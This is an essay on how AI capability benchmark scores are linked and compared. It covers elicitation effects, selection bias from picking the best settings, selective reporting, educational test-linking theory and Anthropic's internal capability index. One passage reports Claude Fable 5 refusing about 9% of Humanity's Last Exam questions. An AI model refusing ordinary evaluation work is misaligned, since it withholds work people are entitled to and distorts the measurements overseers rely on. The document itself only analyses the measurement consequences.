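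Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR research from 2024 in which elicitation changed results on some agentic tasks much more than switching model versions did. Other changes of set-up can matter less. When METR revised its task suite and testing software in January 2026, it attributed only a relatively small share of the change in horizons to the software (METR, 2026). The new tasks had a larger effect. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the old and new horizons of seven models and finds a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With that slope, a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

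Even with a generous budget, evaluators can't measure capability beyond the hardest tasks they have. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since reported that the capabilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Estimates that combine many sources of loss are much weaker evidence than these direct comparisons. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine elicitation choices reduces a model's performance by 5%, 63% remains (0.95⁹). Using fractions taken from published scores, they estimate that a poorly elicited older system reaches about 12% of frontier performance. They present this as an illustration, and it can only be one. The calculation treats the losses as independent, although a larger budget can make up for a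 weak scaffold, and four of the comparisons behind it also switch to a different model.

### When to report a curve

A single score is enough when the score stops rising with compute before the smallest budget in the comparison, as on HealthBench with single runs, or when the question concerns one known budget. Otherwise the score depends on how much compute the evaluator used, and a curve of score against compute is more informative.

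Suppose model A scores 50% with a million tokens and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, while model B scores 48% and gains 10. A leads at a million tokens, the two are level at about 2.5 million, and B leads by 3 points at 10 million. A single capability number for each model cannot represent both A's lead at a million tokens and B's lead at 10 million. The link equation would need a budget term, such as β_m·log(budget), so that each model has its own rate of gain from compute, β, as well as a starting level. AISI's results suggest that this rate has been rising from one generation of models to the next, so assuming a common β would be risky.

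Curves of score against token budget matter most in safety decisions. If a score is still rising at the highest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, and more people will be able to afford larger budgets as token prices fall. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Expense is a real objection, because a run of 50 million tokens uses 20 times as many as a run of 2.5 million, and evaluators need several runs per task. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks.

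### Choosing the best of several settings

Developers who look for the best protocol usually try several settings and report the highest score, so part of the improvement is luck. Epoch AI's standard error for GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond is 2.2 points. If five settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors of that size, the highest score is on average a little over 2.5 points too high. With ten settings, it is 3.4 points too high.

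The real excess is usually smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions and share the error that comes from them. If they share half of the error variance, the excess for five settings falls to 1.8 points. That can still matter in a close ranking. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top 15 models on some professional benchmarks, such as tax and legal reasoning, are all within 3 points of each other.

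Epoch AI's index makes this kind of selection for every model. According to *Included benchmarks*, the index currently takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and hosting company, and combines settings only for models with the same name and release date. The aim is to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, which is close to the second meaning. But the highest scores can come from different settings on different benchmarks, so a model's rating may reflect a combination of settings that nobody could run at once.

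An earlier version of Epoch AI's data rated each reasoning setting separately, with an entry for GPT-5 mini at medium effort, for example. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the value of 150 originally belonged to GPT-5 at medium effort. It now belongs to GPT-5 with its best score on each benchmark. If other settings beat medium effort on some benchmarks, 150 now represents a stronger performance than it did at launch, and ratings from before and after the change are on slightly different scales.

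Taking the maximum score also favours models tested at more settings. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an excess of 2.5 percentage points on a score of 50% adds about 1 point to the index. Because Epoch AI takes the maximum on every benchmark, the excess does not average out as more benchmarks are added. A model tested at five effort levels could gain up to a point over a model tested at one, and GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only 2 points in September.

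Some scores are selected from multiple attempts before they enter the index. For its benchmark based on the card game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI reports the better of each model's two scored playthroughs. This favors models whose scores vary more between playthroughs. If all models' scores vary equally, each model gains the same amount on average and the comparison stays fair.

METR's procedure avoids the problem by choosing the scaffold on a development set of tasks and measuring the result on a separate test set, so a scaffold that did best by luck on the first has no advantage on the second. Developers could get the same protection with little extra effort by using half of their runs to choose a setting and reporting its average score on the other half.

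### Benchmarks that developers leave out

Developers choose which benchmarks to report as well as which settings. Suppose a developer runs eight benchmarks, and its model's scores differ from the index's predictions only by normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the scores above the predictions, it will publish four on average, and they will be too high by an average of 2.4 points. The index does not include the unpublished scores or correct for their absence.

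Leaving out real weaknesses does more damage, because better measurement doesn't reduce the error it causes. A model might be 0.3 logits better than its general level on four benchmarks and 0.3 worse on the other four. With slopes of 0.1, publishing only the first four results raises its rating by 3 points, which makes a specialised model look generally stronger.

Developers sometimes skip benchmarks that are nearly solved, faulty or expensive to run, so an analyst who wants to treat a missing score as a sign of a poor result needs a second model of how developers decide what to publish. Costa found that institutional habits do affect which data are missing from public records. In a sample of 62 systems, estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models and for none of the 35 open-weight ones, while METR horizons existed only for closed models. If an analysis assumes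 the gaps are random, its results will reflect those habits.

Epoch AI's index now accepts developers' own reports for only 14 of its 59 benchmarks, nearly all of them older tests such as MMLU. Selective reporting should therefore have little direct effect on the newest models' ratings, but it can still distort comparisons between old and new models. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* says the company runs every component benchmark itself. Developers therefore cannot choose which scores count, but every score depends on how well one team elicits each model.

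## What it means for two scores to be comparable

A link between two protocols can be good enough to rank models but too rough to measure how far apart they are. People who design school and university exams have the same problem when they link different tests, and they have names for links of different strength. These terms come mainly from Mislevy (1992) and Linn (1993). The US National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) builds on their definitions.

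### Four grades of link

*Equating* is the strictest way of linking scores. It applies to versions of a single test that follow the same plan, have about the same difficulty and precision, and are given under the same conditions. The SAT, an American university admissions test, has many versions, and equating lets an admissions officer treat a 600 the same whichever version an applicant took. Applicants should have no reason to prefer one version. If one were less precise, weak applicants should choose it, because its larger margin of error gives them a better chance of an undeservedly high score.

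*Calibration* links tests of the same attribute that differ in length or precision, such as a short screening test and the full version. Both scores go on one scale, but the score from the short test keeps its larger margin of error. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) avoids the term because some specialists use it for linking tests across school grades and others use it for fitting item response theory models.

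*Concordance* matches the score distributions of two tests that measure similar but not identical things. If a tenth of the people who took both tests scored at least X on the first, and a tenth scored at least Y on the second, a concordance table pairs X with Y. Universities use such tables for the SAT and the ACT. The pairing depends on who took the tests. Mathematics made up half of one SAT total and a quarter of the matching ACT total, so the right table differed for men and women. When different groups take the two tests, the National Research Council calls the matching of distributions *moderation* and considers it the weakest kind of link.

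*Prediction*, or projection, gives the best guess of one score from another, even if the two tests measure different things. The glossary *Linking and Equating Terminology* compares prediction to the relation between height and weight.

### Why a prediction does not run backwards

Suppose the logit scores on benchmarks A and B have a correlation r of 0.8 across models. Measure each score in standard deviations from the average, and call it z. The best straight-line prediction of B from A is

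z_B = r·z_A

If the correlation between scores on A and B is 0.8, a model that is 2 standard deviations above average on A should be about 1.6 above average on B. The prediction is less extreme because an exceptional score usually partly reflects luck or a strength that only A tests. For the same reason, the best prediction of A from B is z_A = r·z_B, so a model with 1.6 on B should have about 1.28 on A. Dividing the B score by the correlation instead gives 1.6/0.8, or 2, which is too high for a typical model with that score on B. The two prediction lines coincide only when the correlation is perfect.

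Predicted scores also vary less than real scores, with a standard deviation r times as large. A results table that fills its gaps with predictions therefore makes the models with missing scores look more average than they are.

Concordance uses z_B = z_A instead, which works in both directions but predicts less well. Compared with guessing the average for every model, prediction reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − r²) and concordance by 1 − √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the scores. At r = 0.8, the reductions are 40% and 37%. Moses cites a rule that testing organisations should publish a concordance only if the correlation is at least 0.866, the value at which prediction halves the error.

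Most pairs of AI benchmarks fall short of that. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which means that predicting one score from the other reduces the error by roughly 32%. Even for benchmarks in the same category, where the correlation is 0.79, the reduction is only about 39%.

Whether a link passes the test also depends on how much the sampled models differ in capability. Suppose two protocols each give scores equal to capability plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.449 logits, the size in Zhu's price study. The correlation between the scores is 0.92 if the models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, but only 0.55 if it is 0.5 logits. The same two protocols could therefore pass on a sample spanning several generations of models and fail on a sample of this year's leading models.

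The conversion formula with slope λ_A/λ_B converts scores between protocols in both directions. Regressing one protocol's logits on the other's across the anchor models instead gives a prediction line, which is flatter by the factor r. If r is 0.9, using the prediction line to convert the scores of a more capable new generation back to an old protocol would understate its lead over the anchor models by 10%.

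### A common scale for American school tests

In 1997 President Clinton proposed national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistical links between existing tests might serve the same purpose. Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could connect state tests, commercial tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know. The council's report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that this was not feasible, and that linking fewer tests would not help unless they were very similar.

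The committee objected to the inferences people would draw from linked scores when the tests differed in content, format, margin of error, use and consequences. It did not doubt that the links could be calculated. A formula can connect a reading test to a mathematics test, but nobody could interpret the result.

Earlier studies had run into each of these problems. In the early 1970s, researchers linked eight commercial reading tests in a study whose first phase involved 200,000 pupils. The conversions were usable, but the relationships between tests differed between racial groups, and changes in the tests had made the results obsolete by the time they were published. A later link between North Carolina's mathematics test and NAEP predicted statewide averages with only modest error, but it needed separate corrections of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made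 it unsuitable for individual pupils.

Links also go out of date when one test has higher stakes. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, probably because teaching came to match the state tests. A link made in the early years would then overestimate later pupils' NAEP scores. AI developers who train towards a popular benchmark could cause the same problem, because an old link from that benchmark to a less popular one would overestimate their new models' scores on the less popular one.

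Small changes in procedure can also add up. NAEP's managers changed several details of the reading assessment in 1984, and the 1986 results showed large drops in scores among 9- and 17-year-olds. Follow-up studies found several very small effects, none of which could have caused the drops alone. An evaluator who checks the prompt, the time limit and the tools separately, and finds each harmless, could miss their combined effect.

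California considered letting school districts choose among linked commercial tests, but many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to their own curriculum. The state eventually chose a single test for everyone. AI developers can already choose which benchmark results to publish.

AI evaluators have one advantage over the committee in that they can run the same model under every protocol, starting fresh each time. Pupils who take two tests get tired, and the first test can suggest answers to the second. With AI models, the only obstacle to collecting the best data for linking is the expense.

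### What each link between AI scores can claim

Changing the scaffold changes the testing conditions, which alone rules out equating, so a link between scaffolds is a concordance at best. The closest case in education is a test that some pupils take on paper and others on a computer. Moses does not expect those scores to be interchangeable even after a linking study, although some reviews found the two versions comparable more often than not.

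It also has to work for more than one group of models. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measures of how much a link differs between groups of test-takers. One compares the converted score for each group, e_g(x), with the converted score from the link for everyone, e(x):

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g·[e_g(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y

Here x is the original score, w_g is the group's share of the sample, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on the target test.

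Suppose the groups are developers, σ_Y is 1 logit, and a new scaffold adds 0.5 logits to developer A's models and 0.1 to developer B's. If each developer supplies half of the anchor models, the common link adds 0.3 logits and the RMSD is 0.2. If A supplies nine tenths of them, the common link adds 0.46 logits and the RMSD falls to 0.12, but the error for B's models grows from 0.2 to 0.36 logits. Moses notes that other test theorists recommend comparing the groups with each other directly, because an average like the RMSD can hide such differences.

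| Link | Grade | Order of models | Gaps between models | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs, same protocol and questions | Equating | Yes, within noise | Yes, within noise | Yes |
| Full benchmark and a subset, otherwise the same protocol | Calibration | Yes, with a wider margin | Yes, with a wider margin | Yes, if the subset stays the same |
| One benchmark in two scaffolds, with anchor models from many developers | Concordance | For large gaps | On average over many models | If old and new models both serve as anchors |
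| Two developers' own scores, no shared models | Moderation | Only within each developer | Only within each developer | Within a developer, while its protocol stays the same |
| General index over many benchmarks | Part calibration, part prediction | For large gaps | Depends on the assumed curve | Depends on the curve and the choice of benchmarks |
| General index to time horizon | Prediction | Roughly | Weakly | Within the range of the data |

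How much a link between two protocols must preserve depends on how the scores will be used. Anthropic recently updated its software for a multiple-choice virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old version and 0.55 with the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59, so the order of the two models reversed. Anthropic considers the versions equivalent and the differences not meaningful. That is reasonable for its safety assessment, because both models score far above the experts' average of 0.221 with either version. For ranking the two models, however, the change of version matters more than the gap between their scores.

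Some protocol changes alter what the score measures. Claude Fable 5 refuses certain questions, and Anthropic offers a fallback in which Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis' index when the fallback answers counted, but that its standing dropped significantly where evaluators counted refusals as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%, so Opus 4.8's answers could account for up to 9 of those points. The protocol with the fallback measures a pair of models, while the one that counts refusals as failures measures Fable 5 alone. A correction for this difference would be specific to Fable 5, and anchor models that answer every question could not help estimate it.

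A general index is the hardest link to classify. It resembles *vertical scaling*, the test theorists' term for putting tests for successive school grades on a single scale, because early AI models took easy benchmarks and later ones took hard benchmarks. Moses reports that the growth a vertical scale shows depends on the method used to build it. In the 1980s, pupils' scores on several such scales bunched together in the higher grades, mostly where the developers had used item response theory. Nobody definitively established why, though later scales have generally not had the problem. A speed-up or slowdown in an AI index could likewise come from the way the scale was built.

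Errors also accumulate in trends that cross several protocol versions if an evaluator links each new version only to the one before. With ten anchor models per change and a standard error of 0.24 logits per link, six changes give a standard error of 0.59 logits between the first version and the last. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's makers linked each new version to four old ones, which made faulty links easier to detect and reduced the effect of any one of them.

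### Ranking models from developers' own reports

The largest published test of such links on developers' own scores measures only how well the links preserve the order of models. Lin and Lin collected developers' scores in a dataset called WildScores. They hid whole families of related benchmarks, estimated one overall level per model from the remaining scores, and compared the resulting order of models with the hidden scores. Their broad panel required each model to have at least one remaining score on a list of ten well-known benchmarks, and their strict panel required three.

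| Method | Rank correlation, broad panel | Rank correlation, strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component, gaps filled with averages | 0.652 | 0.752 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.765 | 0.827 |
| Rising S-shaped curve for each benchmark | 0.802 | 0.839 |
| Straight line for each benchmark (affine factor) | 0.815 | 0.849 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.815 means about 81% of model pairs are in the right order. The curves order 80% of pairs correctly and the simple average 78%, so estimating a separate link for each benchmark adds two or three correct pairs in a hundred. The differences between the straight lines and the equally weighted curves were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

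These correlations don't show whether the gaps between models are right or how much mixed protocols distort the results. On data from Artificial Analysis, where one team runs every test, an extended version of the curve method reached a correlation of 0.904. The common protocol may have helped, but the table was also 64% full, compared with 10.3% for WildScores. On BIG-bench, a collection of small language tasks, the correlation was only 0.249, even though all 30 configurations ran under one protocol. Those models came from three families. The benchmarks and models in the sample can therefore affect the correlation more than whether the protocols match.

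Lin and Lin provide a more direct test, because they removed the 38 benchmarks with conflicting settings but kept the models and the 66 target benchmarks the same. This raised the rank correlation by about 0.02, equivalent to one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred. The correlation rose more, from 0.743 to 0.791, when they used only the ten well-known benchmarks for the estimates.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of protocols, because removing the 38 benchmarks, a quarter of the collection, also changes the collection's subjects, difficulty and gaps. If those benchmarks tested skills unlike those in the 66 targets, dropping them would improve the predictions even if every score had come from one protocol. Lin and Lin therefore attribute the gains to the change in the collection as a whole. All 66 targets passed the screen, so the test also doesn't measure how well anyone could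 convert a score from a benchmark with conflicting protocols.

For a fairer comparison, an evaluator could remove 38 other benchmarks, matched for subject, difficulty and number of scores, and check whether the predictions improved by as much. It would be better still to rerun a sample of the evaluations that gave conflicting scores, using one protocol, and leave the rest of the data unchanged.

Splitting the conflicted benchmarks by protocol would make each of them count several times. Lin and Lin measured the effect of this by adding four copies of a benchmark to the collection. With equal weights, the 354 models moved an average of 1.9 places in the ranking. When similar benchmarks shared their weight, the average fell to 0.6, though one model still moved 44 places.

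### Anthropic's internal index

Developers can also extend a public index with private data. Starting with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has reported an "Anthropic ECI", which applies the method of Epoch AI's public index to a larger set of benchmarks. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It fitted the internal and external scores together on one difficulty scale. It treats each configuration, such as a model with or without written-out reasoning, as a separate model and can rate a model from any subset of the benchmarks.

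Anthropic warns that its index values are not directly comparable with public ones. Only a few models and evaluations appear in both halves of the data, so an error in those few scores could move all of Anthropic's models up or down relative to their rivals. Both scales now set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, but agreement on one model does not give them the same unit. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6 Astra had 166 on the public one in September, but these scores do not show which model is more capable.

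Comparisons within one system card are safer. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic gives the model a score of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), based on 40 benchmarks, and Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), based on 67. Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable. If Opus 5 is slightly weaker, having fewer benchmarks gave it a better chance of coming out ahead, because it made its score less precise. Anthropic also refits the whole index for each update, so a model's score can differ between cards, although it reports that the shifts are well within the error bars.

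The error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. Because any two refits share most of their benchmarks, their results differ less than results from new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread would be half as large as with new sets of the original size. The refits also cannot reveal a protocol effect that all of a model's scores share.

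Anthropic uses the index mainly to look for acceleration. It fits two straight lines to the values of its record-setting models over time, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The origin and unit of the scale do not affect this ratio, because doubling every value doubles both slopes. But if the scale stretched towards the top, so that gaps in the later period came out 1.5 times too large, the ratio would be 1.5 times too high.

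With Claude Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure that model precisely. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The results therefore support a bend in the trend more strongly than they support any estimate of its size.

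### From the index to time horizons

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's index to predict how the new models would do in METR's tests. Barry read the values off the chart in the system card and fitted the logarithm of the time horizon as a straight line in the index. The fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99.

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
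|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The fit is so close that swapping which variable predicts the other would change the line's slope by only about 1%. But the chart covers Anthropic's own models, and both the index and the horizon tend to rise with each release, which makes a high R² easy to get. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar line on held-out models from several developers, the R² was 0.85, which means the slopes of the lines for predicting in each direction differ by 15%.

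The mapping also assumes that the line stays straight for models beyond those used to draw it. METR could not check this with the 50% predictions, because its longest task at the time was 30 hours and very few were longer than 16 hours. Barry expected the 80% horizons to remain within the measurable range. Even if the line is straight, errors in the index become large errors in hours. If a 5-point increase doubles the horizon, as it roughly did on the public index at launch, an interval as wide as the one for Opus 5 covers a 3.6-fold range of horizons.

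The quality of METR's elicitation relative to Anthropic's would also have to be about the same for each new model as it was for earlier ones. If Anthropic's protocols suited Mythos Preview unusually well, the index would overstate the time horizon METR should find.

Barry also noticed that Anthropic's first chart had set the wrong model to 130, using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June original. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The error doesn't affect a mapping fitted to one chart, because the line's intercept shifts to compensate. But an analyst who combined values from the first chart with values from later cards would have counted the correction as progress.
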